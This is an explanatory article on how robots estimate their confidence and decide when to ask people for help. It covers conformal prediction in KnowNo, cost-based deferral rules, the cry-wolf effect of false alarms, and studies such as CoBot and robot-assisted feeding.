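# When robots signal uncertainty and ask people for help: effects on physical safety

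## What does a robot do when it signals doubt or asks for help?

Robots that work around people sometimes fail, and some can estimate beforehand the probability that an action or task will succeed. This estimate is called the robot's confidence. A robot with low confidence can show the estimate to people nearby, raise an alarm, ask a question or hand over control. This is meant to let a person who sees better, knows more or has free hands step in before something breaks or someone gets hurt.

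*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes a kitchen robot whose user tells it to put "the bowl" in the microwave. A plastic bowl and a metal bowl are on the counter. The user means the plastic one, and the metal one could damage the microwave or start a fire. A language model lists possible next steps and scores each one. The system then discards the steps that score below a threshold, which the researchers set beforehand with a statistical method called conformal prediction. If only one step remains, the robot carries it out. If "plastic bowl" and "metal bowl" both remain, the robot asks which one the user means. The user says plastic, and the robot picks up the plastic bowl.

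That exchange includes every step in the process. The robot first estimates its uncertainty. An escalation trigger, the rule that makes a robot stop acting alone, then turns the estimate into a signal or a request for help. A person notices and responds, the robot acts on the response, and harm may or may not result.

The safety benefit is lost if any step fails. For example, if the language model gives the metal bowl a very high score and the plastic one almost nothing, the robot microwaves the metal bowl without asking, and the microwave sparks. Such confident mistakes are common in language models, and Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, also found them in the image-and-text models that some robots use to check their own planned movements. Even when the scores are good, the robot never asks if the threshold is so strict that only the top option ever passes.

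A request for help can also fail because the person misses it, ignores it or gives an answer that weakens a safeguard. In *Robot, asker of questions* (Fong, Thorpe and Baur, 2003), eight volunteers drove a small robot around a cluttered laboratory using a handheld computer, on which an indicator blinked whenever the robot had a question. Some volunteers were too busy driving to notice it, and questions with a time limit expired unread. Another assumed the robot was repeating the same question and ignored it. When the robot stopped because of a simulated rise in temperature and asked for a new safety limit, one volunteer set it "really high so I won't be bothered again".

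The robot then has to act on the answer. Ren and colleagues' guaranteed success rate assumes that the person's help is accurate and, as Yuan and colleagues point out, that the arm can carry out whatever plan the person picks. A robot can ask a good question, hear "plastic", and still fail by dropping the bowl. The guarantee also covers only task completion, so a failure that leaves dinner cold counts the same as one that starts a kitchen fire.

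Asking for help protects people only if several steps all succeed, so small failure rates compound. If the estimate flags the dangerous case, the trigger fires, the person notices, the person answers correctly and the robot executes the answer, each nine times in ten and independently, then people are protected in 0.9⁵, or about 59%, of dangerous cases. Specialists in workplace warnings have long reasoned this way. *A Communication–Human Information Processing (C–HIP) approach to warning effectiveness in the workplace* (Conzola and Wogalter, 2001) follows a warning through attention, comprehension, beliefs, motivation and compliance, and treats every stage as a possible bottleneck. *Understanding the Uncertainty Loop of Human-Robot Interaction* (Leusmann, Wang and colleagues) describes a comparable loop for robots and includes the person's own doubt in it. If a user answers "the plastic one,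 I think" and the robot treats that as certain, it loses the information that the user was unsure.

### Where the doubt comes from

Whether a person can help depends on why the robot is unsure. Roboticists often use "uncertainty" and "ambiguity" interchangeably. Sun, Weber and colleagues (2026) try to correct this with household examples in *Uncertainty, Vagueness, and Ambiguity in Human-Robot Interaction*. "Pick up the apple on the table" is ambiguous if there are several apples. "Clean this table thoroughly" is vague because nobody has defined how clean is thorough. The speaker can clarify either instruction in a few words, and often only the speaker can, because the robot can't tell which apple someone wants by looking around the room.

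When a robot is uncertain because of poor perception, Sun and colleagues would have it move and look. For example, a robot that has to fetch a toy car from under the table, but cannot see the car, could get the information it needs by looking around the room. Asking a person is sometimes quicker. The robot in *Knowing When to Ask* (2026) plans a route among objects that may or may not block its way, and it can ask people about some of them. The planner's calculation includes a penalty for each query, so asking about everything is rarely the best plan.

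When a robot's training has not prepared it for a situation, a verbal answer may not help. Yuan and colleagues work with a robot arm that inserts a block into a hole. If the robot is unsure which hole the user wants, asking "left or right?" resolves the doubt. If the arm lacks the precision to get the block in, an answer changes nothing, and a person has to correct the movement itself. The researchers' system generates several candidate movements, predicts how each would turn out and compares the predictions with the instruction. If there is one good candidate, the robot acts, and if several are plausible, it asks a question. If only "none of the above" remains, it requests a physical intervention, and the system later trains on the correction. Sorting cases this way saves the user effort, because answering a question takes a second or two and guiding an arm takes much longer.

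Some doubt comes from chance in the physical world, and a person's answer cannot remove it. A robot carrying a glass to another room cannot predict exactly where people will walk, and neither can the person it asks. That person can still decide that the risk is not worth taking and carry the glass instead, and the robot can slow down.

### Kinds of signal, and who receives them

Signals differ in how much work they leave to the person. A continuous display shows the robot's confidence and leaves people to decide when it matters. For example, the automated vehicle in *Uncertainty on Display* (2025) conveyed its confidence to pedestrians as exact values or through hesitant motion. An alert, such as a tone or the blinking indicator in Fong's laboratory, interrupts people but need not explain what is wrong. A question identifies what the robot needs to know and requires an answer. When its certainty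 is low, the robot in Brown University's *Robot uses social feedback to fetch objects intelligently* (2017) hovers its gripper over its best guess and asks "this one?" Otherwise, it hands over the object without asking.

A transfer of control requires the most from the person, who must understand a situation that the robot could not handle before steering the vehicle or moving the arm. Until the person is ready, the robot needs a fallback state, which is what it does when it stops following its plan, such as braking, holding still, retreating or pulling over.

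Who receives the request matters as much as its form. A co-worker standing at the counter can see both bowls and grab the wrong one before it goes in, but is also within reach of the robot's arm. A remote operator can't be hit by the robot but sees only what the cameras send. One volunteer in Fong and colleagues' study complained about the question "Can I drive through?", which came with a camera image that did not make clear what the robot would be driving through. Robotaxi companies have built support operations staffed by remote operators in this position.

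Bystanders are an unusual case because they have no training and no duty to respond, and they may be the ones who get hurt. They include pedestrians at a crossing and people waiting for a lift. In *Uncertainty on Display*, explicit confidence values increased pedestrians' trust and sense of safety, particularly when the vehicle's confidence was high. This increase is only good if the vehicle's confidence is justified.

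### Calibration, errors and reliance

Calibration is the usual test of that. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), which deals with neural networks that turn camera images and an instruction directly into robot movements, gives the standard definition. Let *C* be the confidence that the robot reports and let *Y* be 1 if the task succeeds and 0 if it fails. The robot is perfectly calibrated if

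P(*Y* = 1 | *C* = *c*) = *c* for every value of *c* between 0 and 1.

In plain terms, of the trials on which the robot reports 80% confidence, 80% succeed.

A robot that succeeds at 70% of its tasks and reports 70% confidence before each one is perfectly calibrated, but its reports don't show people which tasks to watch. That requires discrimination, meaning that the robot's doubt is higher before failures than before successes. *CalVLA* (2026) distinguishes the two properties. It also notes that when a network learns by imitating demonstrations, the probabilities it assigns to its own movements need not predict success, because this training doesn't explicitly teach it whether its behavior will work.

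A trigger that acts on the estimate can make two kinds of error, false alarms and missed failures. Suppose a robot would fail at 10 of 100 tasks if left alone. It asks for help on 20 of the 100, so its help rate is 20%. It would have failed at 8 of those 20 tasks. The other 12 requests are false alarms, because the robot would have succeeded without help. The 2 failures that occur without a request are missed failures. A more sensitive trigger might catch those 2, but with more false alarms.

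Needless requests annoy people and can also leave a robot without an answer later, when it does need one. The robot in Fong's laboratory stopped and asked about its power limit whenever battery voltage dropped below a threshold. Because the voltage dipped during tight turns, the robot could ask several times in a row. Volunteers grew tired of the repeats, and some stopped reading the questions.

How people act on a signal also differs from how they feel about the robot. Lee and See define trust as an attitude, the belief that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. *A Review on Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Rezaei Khavas, 2021) calls this definition one of the most thorough. Reliance is behavior, such as how closely people monitor a robot, when they intervene and whether they override it (*Trust in Autonomous Human–Robot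 Collaboration*, 2026). Someone can give a robot six out of seven on a trust questionnaire and still keep a hand on the stop button. Rezaei Khavas warns that people report more trust in hypothetical situations than they would show with something at stake, which is a reason to be careful with questionnaire results about safety. The review also describes two errors in reliance: misuse, when people accept whatever the robot proposes, and disuse, when they reject help that it could have given.

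People rely on a machine appropriately when they accept its output if it is right and reject it if it is wrong. Showing them a confidence figure does not guarantee this. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment by Zhang and colleagues, with software advice rather than a robot, in which people accepted high-confidence recommendations more often than low-confidence ones. Their decisions did not improve, because they struggled with the same cases as the machine. The same problem can occur in the kitchen. A metal bowl under white enamel may look like plastic to both the camera and the user, so the wrong bowl can still go in even though the robot was right to doubt and the user was right to check. A signal can therefore change how people rely on a robot without improving the task. Even a signal that does improve the task may not prevent any injuries, if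 the errors it prevents were harmless.

### From supervisory control to CoBot

The first machines that let people work at a distance did not report uncertainty. Around 1945, Goertz, at Argonne National Laboratory, developed mechanical arms that let an operator handle radioactive material from outside a sealed cell. According to Sheridan's *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics*, cameras and electrical controls later let operators work from any distance, and by 1965 experiments had shown how much a delayed signal hinders steering. Supervisory control offered a way around the delay. A person sends goals and constraints, and the machine does the work using its own sensors and reports its progress and difficulties. Sheridan's *Automation* lists the supervisor's functions as planning, programming, monitoring, diagnosing problems, intervening and learning from experience. The supervisor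 is still responsible for noticing much of what goes wrong. Fong's 2003 robot took on some of that responsibility by asking questions as it drove, and it treated the person as a limited resource.

Carnegie Mellon University's CoBot robots asked for help from people who happened to be in the building. They could find their way around an office but had no arms, so they could not open doors, pick up coffee cups or press lift buttons. *An Effective Personal Mobile Robot Agent Through Symbiotic Human-Robot Interaction* (Rosenthal, Biswas and Veloso, 2010) has the robot ask if *p*, its probability of success, is below a threshold. For opening a door *p* was zero, so the robot always asked. For driving, *p* depended on a set of guesses about the robot's location, and the robot could ask when the guesses were too spread out or implied different next moves. *Symbiotic-Autonomous Service Robots for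 User-Requested Tasks in a Multi-Floor Building* (Veloso, Biswas and colleagues, 2012) describes two weeks in which CoBot-2 asked people at the lift to press the button, identify the right car, hold the door and announce the floor. If someone named the wrong floor, the robot recognized the mistake from a marker outside the lift and asked for help getting back in. If nobody answered at the lift for five minutes, it emailed the researchers. It completed 140 tasks in 9 hours and 13 minutes, and spent about a quarter of that time waiting for people: 1 hour and 2 minutes for help at the lift, and 1 hour and 18 minutes for those who had requested the tasks. In *Mobile Robot Planning to Seek Help with Spatially-Situated Tasks* (Rosenthal and Veloso, 2012), the robot fetched somebody from an office if nobody turned up, and a survey of 50 people found that willingness to help depended on how recently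 and how often the robot had asked before. Four CoBots went on to cover more than 1,000 km in three years, according to *CoBots* (Veloso, Biswas and colleagues). The two-week trial showed that office workers will help a robot, and how long the robot waits for them. Its published results cover distance, tasks and time but not collisions or injuries, so they do not show whether asking made anyone safer.

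## When is asking for help worth its cost?

Asking for help can cause delays, like CoBot-2's waits at the lift. It also takes somebody's effort, and the answer may be wrong. A robot should ask when the harm it can expect from carrying on alone outweighs these drawbacks combined, and a short calculation shows when it does.

### The cost rule

Let *p* be the probability that the robot fails if it acts alone, and let *L* be the loss from a failure. Acting alone then costs *pL* on average. If the robot asks, the person spends effort *c*, the wait costs *w*, and the person makes a mistake with probability *h*, which leads to the same loss *L*. Asking costs *c* + *w* + *hL* on average, so it is the cheaper choice if

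*pL* > *c* + *w* + *hL*.

Dividing by *L* gives the threshold:

*p* > (*c* + *w*)/*L* + *h*.

For example, suppose a failure takes 100 minutes of people's time to clean up and repair, answering a request takes 1 minute, and the delay takes another. If the person errs 5% of the time, the robot should ask whenever its chance of failing is above 2/100 + 5% = 7%. If the person errs 20% of the time, that threshold rises to 22%. The helper's reliability matters far more here than the helper's time, because the threshold would fall by only 2 percentage points if asking took no time at all.

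*h* should be the person's error rate on the cases the robot asks about, which may be harder than average. The enameled metal bowl can fool the user as well as the camera, so *h* is about as high as *p* there and asking gains nothing.

The rule also depends on somebody answering. If a person answers with probability *a*, and the robot otherwise carries on alone after the wait, the threshold becomes (*c* + *w*)/(*aL*) + *h*. If the careful helper in the example answers only one request in four, the threshold rises from 0.07 to 0.13.

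### Chow's rule

Chow derived an early version of this rule for pattern recognition in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). The machine either labels an input or abstains. A wrong label costs 1, and abstaining costs a smaller amount *k*. In the version given in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023), the machine should abstain if the probability of its best label is 1 − *k* or lower. This is the cost rule with *L* = 1, *k* = *c* + *w* and *h* = 0. The cost of abstaining can also vary between cases, such as when the person is sometimes busy.

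*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020), by Mozannar and Sontag, adds the missing *h*, the expert's probability of error. The expert, who may have information the machine lacks, takes over when the machine abstains, and the expert's errors count toward the total cost. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) derives the same kind of rule for passing a case from one classifier to a second. Handing over is worthwhile if the expected drop in errors, *p* − *h*, exceeds the cost of the second opinion.

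Failures also differ in how much harm they do. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) accounts for this by comparing the cost of abstaining with the expected loss of the best available answer. Suppose a robot can carry a full pan across the kitchen, with a 4% chance of a spill and a loss of 100 if it spills, or slide it along the counter, with a 10% chance of a spill and a loss of 10. The expected loss is 4 for carrying and 1 for sliding. If asking for help costs 2, the robot should slide the pan without asking, even though sliding is more likely to cause a spill.

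Deciding whether to ask doesn't always require a precise value of *p*. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with *k* = 0.2, in which the machine only has to know whether its best label has a probability above 0.8, so 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. A wrong decision also loses little time when *p* is close to the threshold. In the example with a 7% threshold, a robot that fails to ask when *p* is 0.08 loses 8 − 7 = 1 minute on average, compared with 50 − 7 = 43 minutes when *p* is 0.5.

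The serious mistake is therefore a confident one, such as estimating a probability at 2% when it is actually 50%. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule does not give the best balance between errors and abstentions if the estimated probabilities are wrong. Designers can address this by calibrating a threshold on recorded data, though keeping it calibrated is a separate problem.

### When nobody can undo the mistake

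Irreversible actions deserve a lower threshold because they raise *L*. If a robot drops a sponge, somebody picks it up. If it pours boiling water on a hand, nobody can reverse the burn. With *c* + *w* fixed at 2, the thresholds are:

| Loss from a failure (*L*) | Person errs 5% of the time | Person errs 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| 1,000 | 0.052 | 0.202 |

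The threshold never falls below *h*, however high the stakes. A robot that fails 4% of the time should not consult someone who errs 5% of the time, even about boiling water. But it may have a better option than acting. At *L* = 1,000, the average loss is 40 from acting and 52 from asking. If the average loss from leaving the kettle alone is 10, the robot should do that instead.

In *When to Ask for Help*, Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) studied simulated learning agents that could get into states they couldn't reverse. In a typical case, a robot arm pushes an object off a table and out of reach, and can't continue practicing until somebody puts it back. The researchers penalized the agent for entering such states. They also trained a classifier to estimate whether the agent could still recover, and had the agent request help when that estimate fell below 0.5.

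Training the classifier requires a person to label past states as reversible or not. Every state that follows an irreversible one is also irreversible, so a binary search can find the first irreversible state with a few questions. In a maze task, about 3,260 labels covered 200,000 states. In two object-handling tasks, the agents needed 80 and 124 interventions, about one for every 25,000 steps. Earlier methods needed up to 15 times as many.

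These results support a narrower point than the cost rule does, because the agent asks once it is probably already stuck. The 0.5 threshold therefore concerns damage that has happened, not the risk of the next action. Asking that late is fine for a mug on the floor, which a person can put back, but a robot with a kettle has to ask before it pours. The penalty for entering irreversible states is closer to what physical safety requires, but Xie and colleagues tested it only in simulation, where agents entered many such states before they learned to avoid them.

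### Why most alerts can be false

A low threshold produces more requests, and if failures are rare, most of those requests will be unnecessary. Suppose a robot would fail at 2% of its steps. Its detector catches 90% of these failures and also raises an alert on 5% of the steps that would have succeeded. In 1,000 steps there are 20 failures, of which the detector catches 18. It also raises 49 false alarms on the other 980 steps. Only 18 of the 67 alerts are real:

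P(failure | alert) = (0.02 × 0.90) / (0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 0.27.

Alarm researchers call this figure the positive predictive value. It depends on both the detector and the base rate, which is how common failures are. If the robot improves until it fails at only 0.5% of steps but the detector stays the same, just 8% of alerts are real. A better robot's alerts are therefore less believable unless its detector improves too. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995), in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, note that even very sensitive detectors with strict thresholds often have a low positive predictive value. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) describes an extreme case, a West African air traffic system that warns controllers when aircraft may be getting too close together. Experts reviewed 315 of its alerts from an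 11-month period and judged 313 to be false.

An alert with a 27% chance of being real can still be well worth answering. In the example with the careful helper, any chance above 7% justifies a request. Without alerts, the 20 failures take up 2,000 minutes per 1,000 steps. With alerts, the total falls to 669 minutes, as long as the person keeps answering all of them. The 67 requests take 7 minutes each, or 469 minutes, and the two missed failures take the other 200.

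### The cry-wolf effect

People often stop answering alarms when many of them are false, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995) measured this effect in 138 undergraduates, who worked on a demanding task while alarms sounded. Of these alarms, 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students answered alarms roughly as often as they expected them to be true, which is called probability matching. The other 10% tended to answer all of them or none.

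Matching is a poor strategy under the cost rule, because if one alert is worth answering, so is every other alert that is equally likely to be real. A person who answers 27% of the example robot's alerts without knowing which are real lets about 13 of the 18 detected failures happen. The total cost rises from 669 minutes to about 1,700, which is not much better than with no alerts.

People are much less likely to ignore alarms when they can check them. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, ran four experiments with 256 participants, using alarm systems in which between 10% and 90% of alarms were real. In the first experiment, participants could not check alarms, and when half or fewer were real, most people left a substantial number unanswered. In the second, they could look at the underlying data, though this took time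 from another task, and they ignored far fewer. This held even when checking took more effort, although an additional task affected the result. Manzey and colleagues also summarize Getty's experiments, in which people reacted quickly when at least 39% of warnings were real but clearly more slowly at 25%, which is close to the example robot's 27%.

Professionals do not always show the effect. In *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined radar records around 497 conflict alerts at five American control centers. Of these alerts, 47% were false, yet controllers at centers with more false alerts did not ignore true ones or respond late more often. Controllers often acted before the alert sounded. Much of the difference is probably because they watch the traffic themselves, so an alert adds to what they already know. Their alerts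 were also real about twice as often as those in the robot example. A person who is busy elsewhere when a robot calls is in a situation more like the students'.

Results from driving are mixed. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* cites simulator studies in which false alarms made drivers less likely to comply with collision warnings, and others in which compliance hardly changed.

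*Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* explains that designers of safety systems usually set alarm thresholds very low to miss as few dangerous events as possible. The cost rule supports this if *L* is large and people always respond. If extra alerts make people respond less, the designer has to count that loss too, and a higher threshold may protect people better. The patient-monitoring experiment in *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings* suggests that cutting alarms can help. Fifteen participants worked with default thresholds and 15 with thresholds adjusted to the patients' conditions. The second group had fewer alarms and responded to a larger share of them.

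### Learning what a question costs

The burden of a question depends on who receives it, what that person is doing and how many questions came before. Banerjee, Jenamani and colleagues (2024), in *To Ask or Not To Ask*, used data to estimate this burden for a robot that feeds people who cannot feed themselves. The robot picks up bite-sized food with a fork, and a way of skewering that works on a carrot can fail on a banana. It can choose among six ways itself or ask the user which one to use.

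The researchers treat this as a contextual bandit problem. In such a problem, a learner sees a situation, picks one of several actions and finds out only how well that action worked. The robot turns an image of the food into a list of 2,048 numbers and uses them to estimate each action's chance of success, with a margin of uncertainty. It then takes a pessimistic estimate for the best action and an optimistic estimate for the runner-up. The robot asks if

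(optimistic estimate for the runner-up) − (pessimistic estimate for the best) > *s* × (predicted workload),

where *s* is a scaling factor that sets how heavily workload counts.

Suppose the best action has an estimated success rate of 0.7, the runner-up has 0.6, and both margins are 0.3. The gap is the runner-up's upper bound minus the best action's lower bound, or 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5. If the workload side of the inequality is 0.4, the robot asks. After more experience with the food, the margins might shrink to 0.1 and the gap to 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1, so the robot acts alone. The gap measures how much the robot might lose by choosing the wrong action. If all six actions are known to work badly, the gap is small and the robot does not ask, which makes sense because the user can only choose from the same six.

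To predict workload, the researchers ran an online study with 14 people with mobility limitations, 3 occupational therapists who simulated such limitations, and 89 people without them. Participants answered a robot's questions while doing arithmetic, transcribing video or doing nothing else. Some questions were multiple choice, while others required drawing a box around a food item or explaining why the robot had failed. After each question, participants rated how much effort it took. Average workload on a normalized scale was 0.40 for the people with limitations and the therapists, and 0.36 for the others, a small but statistically significant difference.

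That difference had large effects in simulation. With a workload model based on people without limitations, the robot asked about 87% of food items and succeeded on an average of 0.67 of attempts, compared with 0.29 if it never asked and 0.73 if it always asked. With a model based on people with limitations and the therapists, it asked about 33% of items, and its success rate dropped to 0.34. Its combined score for success and workload, 0.342, was no better than never asking (0.354) or always asking (0.359), given the noise in the results. The second model was based on about a sixth as much data, so part of the drop may reflect a worse model rather than a real preference for fewer questions.

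The method did better in a test with a real robot arm and 19 users, 18 of whom had no mobility limitations. Each plate held a piece of banana, a carrot and a piece of cantaloupe, and the robot had up to three attempts at each. It picked up an average of 2.00 items per plate on its own, 2.68 when it always asked and 2.53 when it asked selectively. The selective robot asked 1.74 questions per plate instead of 3, mostly about the banana, and users' reported workload rose 47% less than with constant asking.

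The remaining participant, who had multiple sclerosis, reported low workload with every method. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that this may be because the participant often asks for help in daily life, or because the questions were simple. This result comes from only one person, but it is a reason not to assume that disabled users want fewer questions.

The algorithm assumes that the user always names the best action, so *h* is zero. It also treats every failed attempt as equally bad, which is reasonable when a banana slice slips off a fork, but not when the fork is near someone's face. The study measured food pickup and workload, so it doesn't show whether asking prevented any injuries.

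### Predicting who will help

The CoBot survey had already linked willingness to help to the timing and number of earlier requests. In *Modeling Human Helpfulness with Individual and Contextual Factors for Robot Planning*, Nanavati, Mavrogiannis and colleagues (2021) used such factors to predict whether people would help. Their 140 online participants played an IT administrator who hurried between rooms in a virtual office while a mail robot asked to be led to its destination. Participants ignored 45.3% of the 1,260 requests, declined 21.3%, and led the robot to the right room in 29.3%. In the rest, their help was mistaken or incomplete.

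The model has the form

P(help) = 1 / (1 + e^−*f*), with *f* = *u* − 0.05 − 5.90*b* − 8.60*bq*.

Here *u* is the person's own helpfulness, which the robot cannot observe directly and which averages zero across people. Busyness, *b*, is the minimum time the person needs to reach the next task, divided by the time available. The variable *q* is the share of the last five encounters in which the robot asked for help.

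With these values, an average person with free time helps about 49% of the time, regardless of how often the robot has asked. An average person with just enough time to help and still meet the deadline (*b* = 1/7) helps 24% of the time if the robot has made one request in the last five encounters, and 11% if it has made five. People also differ widely. Someone whose *u* is one standard deviation above average helps about 92% of the time when free.

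The robot in the follow-up experiment could ask for help or guess among 31 rooms. It earned 1 point for reaching the right room and lost 0.2 points for each request. In the cost rule, *p* is therefore 30/31, *L* is 1 and *c* + *w* is 0.2, so a single request is worthwhile if the person's chance of helping is above about 21%. By this rule, an average person who is moderately busy is barely worth asking after one recent request, and not worth asking after five. Unlike the rule, the robot's planner also looks ahead, and it sometimes asks a stranger partly to learn how helpful that person is.

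In two comparisons with 50 people each, the full model scored 2.74 points on average, compared with 1.87 for a model that ignored individual differences and 1.80 for one that ignored busyness and past requests. The full model made fewer requests (7.76, compared with 9.64 and 10.40) but received slightly more help. People rejected about four of its requests, compared with more than six for each alternative. One participant noticed that the robot "stayed away after telling it no".

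These were online games with one person in the office at a time, so the exact numbers may not hold in a real building. Nanavati and colleagues also warn that seeking out helpful people may be unfair, because it gives them more work. Women could end up with most of that work, since people tend to expect more help from women. The researchers suggest penalizing the robot for asking the same person repeatedly.

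Later studies examine factors that these models leave out. In *Encouraging Bystander Assistance for Urban Robots* (2024), most participants helped a robot in the street, but the physical effort led two to refuse to push it free when it got stuck. The style of the request made a statistically significant difference only in this scenario, which demanded the most effort. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) train a robot to predict whether human help will improve its progress.

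A reliable helper can become less reliable over time. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) lets the helper's error rate vary, so the best moment to hand over varies too. If a remote operator's error rate rises from 5% to 12% during a long shift, the threshold for asking in the 100-minute example rises from 0.07 to 0.14. A robot with a 10% chance of failing should ask for help at the start of the shift, but by the end it should act alone or not act at all.

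## How can a robot that plans in language tell when to ask?

The cost rule needs a probability of failure, but a robot that plans with a language model has no reliable estimate of it. The model assigns a probability to everything it writes, and a wrong plan can get a high probability. Ren and colleagues built a method named KnowNo to deal with this, and much of the later work extends it or competes with it. KnowNo uses the model's probabilities unchanged. It checks past cases to find how low the probability of the right answer sometimes falls, and the robot then keeps every option with at least that probability.

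### From a plan to a multiple-choice question

A language model writes in short pieces of text, or tokens, and gives each one a probability based on those before it. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of a whole sentence, so long sentences tend to score lower than short ones, regardless of quality. The model also splits probability between different wordings of the same plan, such as "Open the top drawer and put the sponge in it" and "put the sponge in the top drawer by first opening it."

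KnowNo avoids both problems with two prompts. The first contains a description of the scene, the user's instruction and a few worked examples, and the model responds with four different next steps, labeled A to D. The software adds a fifth option, E, for "an option not listed here". The model then picks a letter in response to the second prompt. Every answer is a single token, so length no longer affects its probability, and the probabilities of the five letters serve as the robot's confidence in the five options.

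Those probabilities can still be badly off. GPT-3.5, one of the models Ren and colleagues tried, favored the letters D and E over A and B.

### Setting the cut-off

Split conformal prediction turns such figures into a rule with a known error rate. The designer first collects calibration cases, each consisting of a scene and an instruction for which a person has marked the right option. Each case gets a nonconformity score, equal to 1 minus the model's confidence in the right option. A score of 0.9 means the model gave the right option a confidence of only 0.1.

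Let *N* be the number of calibration cases and ε the error rate that the designer will accept. The designer sorts the scores and takes the *k*-th smallest, where

*k* = (*N* + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up.

With 19 cases and a 10% error target, *k* is 20 × 0.9 = 18. If the 18th smallest score is 0.85, the robot keeps every option with a confidence of at least 1 − 0.85 = 0.15.

In the kitchen, the model gives the plastic bowl 0.55, the metal bowl 0.30, and each of the other three options 0.05. Both bowls pass the cut-off and form the prediction set. Because the set has more than one member, the robot asks. If the model had given the plastic bowl 0.90 and the metal bowl 0.05, only the plastic bowl would have passed and the robot would have acted alone.

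The robot can act alone without high confidence in its best option. If the plastic bowl scores 0.55 and no other option scores more than 0.12, the robot puts the bowl in the microwave without asking. A score of 0.55 doesn't mean a 55% chance of being right, so acting on it need not be reckless.

The 10% error rate comes from a simple argument about ranking. The new case is the twentieth, after the 19 calibration cases. Suppose all 20 are exchangeable, so that shuffling them would not change their joint distribution. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking. It takes one of the lowest 18 places 18/20 = 90% of the time, and whenever it does, the right option passes the cut-off. In general,

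P(*y* is in *C*(*x*)) ≥ 1 − ε,

where *x* is the information given to the model, *y* is the right option and *C*(*x*) is the prediction set. This is the coverage guarantee. It fails if the robot's work stops resembling the calibration cases, for example because it moves to another kitchen.

The argument does not require a good model. A poor model often assigns low confidence to the right option, so the cut-off falls, the sets of options grow and the robot asks for help more often. When Ren and colleagues replaced Google's PaLM-2L with GPT-3.5 in a planning test, the share of correct plans stayed at 0.87, but the help rate rose from 0.67 to 0.86.

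### Long tasks and unlucky calibration sets

A guarantee of 90% for each step is weak if the task has many steps, because errors compound. The steps are also not exchangeable, because what the robot sees at step three depends on what it did at step two.

Ren and colleagues treat each sequence of steps as one calibration case. The sequence's confidence is the lowest confidence that the model gives the right option at any step. If the right options in a three-step task get 0.70, 0.20 and 0.90, the sequence gets 0.20 and its nonconformity score is 0.80. The designer sets the cut-off from these sequence scores, and the robot applies it at every step. If the right option with the lowest confidence passes the cut-off, the others do too, so the guarantee covers the whole task. The drawback is that the cut-off is lower, so the robot asks more questions, including at steps where the model was already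 right.

The coverage guarantee is also an average over all the calibration sets a designer might have collected, but a real designer collects only one, which may be unrepresentative. With 19 calibration cases and a 10% error target, true coverage follows a beta distribution with parameters 18 and 2. Its average is 90%, but about one designer in 100 would get a cut-off that keeps the right option less than 70% of the time.

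The researchers fix this with a stronger guarantee for a single calibration set. With probability 1 − δ, that set gives a coverage of at least

the δ-quantile of Beta(*N* + 1 − *v*, *v*), with *v* = (*N* + 1)ε′, rounded down.

Here ε′ is the error rate used to set the cut-off, and the designer lowers it until the quantile reaches the real target. Ren and colleagues used 400 cases and δ = 0.01. For a target of 85%, this means setting the cut-off as if the target were about 89%. Labeling the 400 cases took about 1.5 hours for single-step tasks and 4 hours for multi-step ones.

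### Results on real robots

In one test, a robot arm sorted three toy food items according to a person's preferences, but the model had information about only some of those preferences. In another, a mobile robot in an office kitchen picked up objects, put them in drawers, or threw them away. Some of its instructions were ambiguous, and some could be read in an unsafe way. The comparison method, Simple Set, adds options in order of the model's confidence, highest first, until their total confidence passes a chosen level. It isn't calibrated, so the researchers tuned that level by hand in simulation to match KnowNo's planning success.

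| Test and method | Correct plans | Completed tasks | Help rate (tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting, KnowNo (75% target) | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Sorting, Simple Set | 0.76 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| Sorting, no help | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0 |
| Kitchen, KnowNo (85% target) | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Kitchen, Simple Set | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Kitchen, no help | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0 |

Asking for help almost doubled the robot's success in the sorting test, but it asked in 92% of trials. Without help, it would have planned wrongly in about 59% of trials, so at least a third of trials involved an unnecessary request. Calibration saved some effort compared with Simple Set, but the robot still relied heavily on people.

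The kitchen robot met its target for plans, choosing correctly 87% of the time. It completed 76% of its tasks, which was below the target, because the arm sometimes failed to do what the plan required, and the guarantee doesn't cover those failures.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee also depends on accurate perception. KnowNo's language model works from a text description of the scene, so if the object detector labels a steel bowl "plastic bowl", the model may confidently choose that bowl and the robot won't ask for help.

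Inaccurate help also weakens the guarantee. The kitchen robot asked for help on 67% of its tasks, so a person who picked the wrong option 5% of the time would spoil about 3% of all tasks. If several sequences of steps are acceptable, the proof requires the person to choose the acceptable option that the model ranks highest, and KnowNo lists the options in order of rank to encourage this. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) warns that researchers know little about how people use prediction sets and have put coverage ahead of properties that may matter more to people, such as how serious the consequences of their decisions are.

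A cold dinner and a fire count equally as failures under the guarantee, so a target of 85% allows 15 failures of any kind in 100 tasks. If five of those tasks could start a fire, the robot could get all five wrong and still meet its target.

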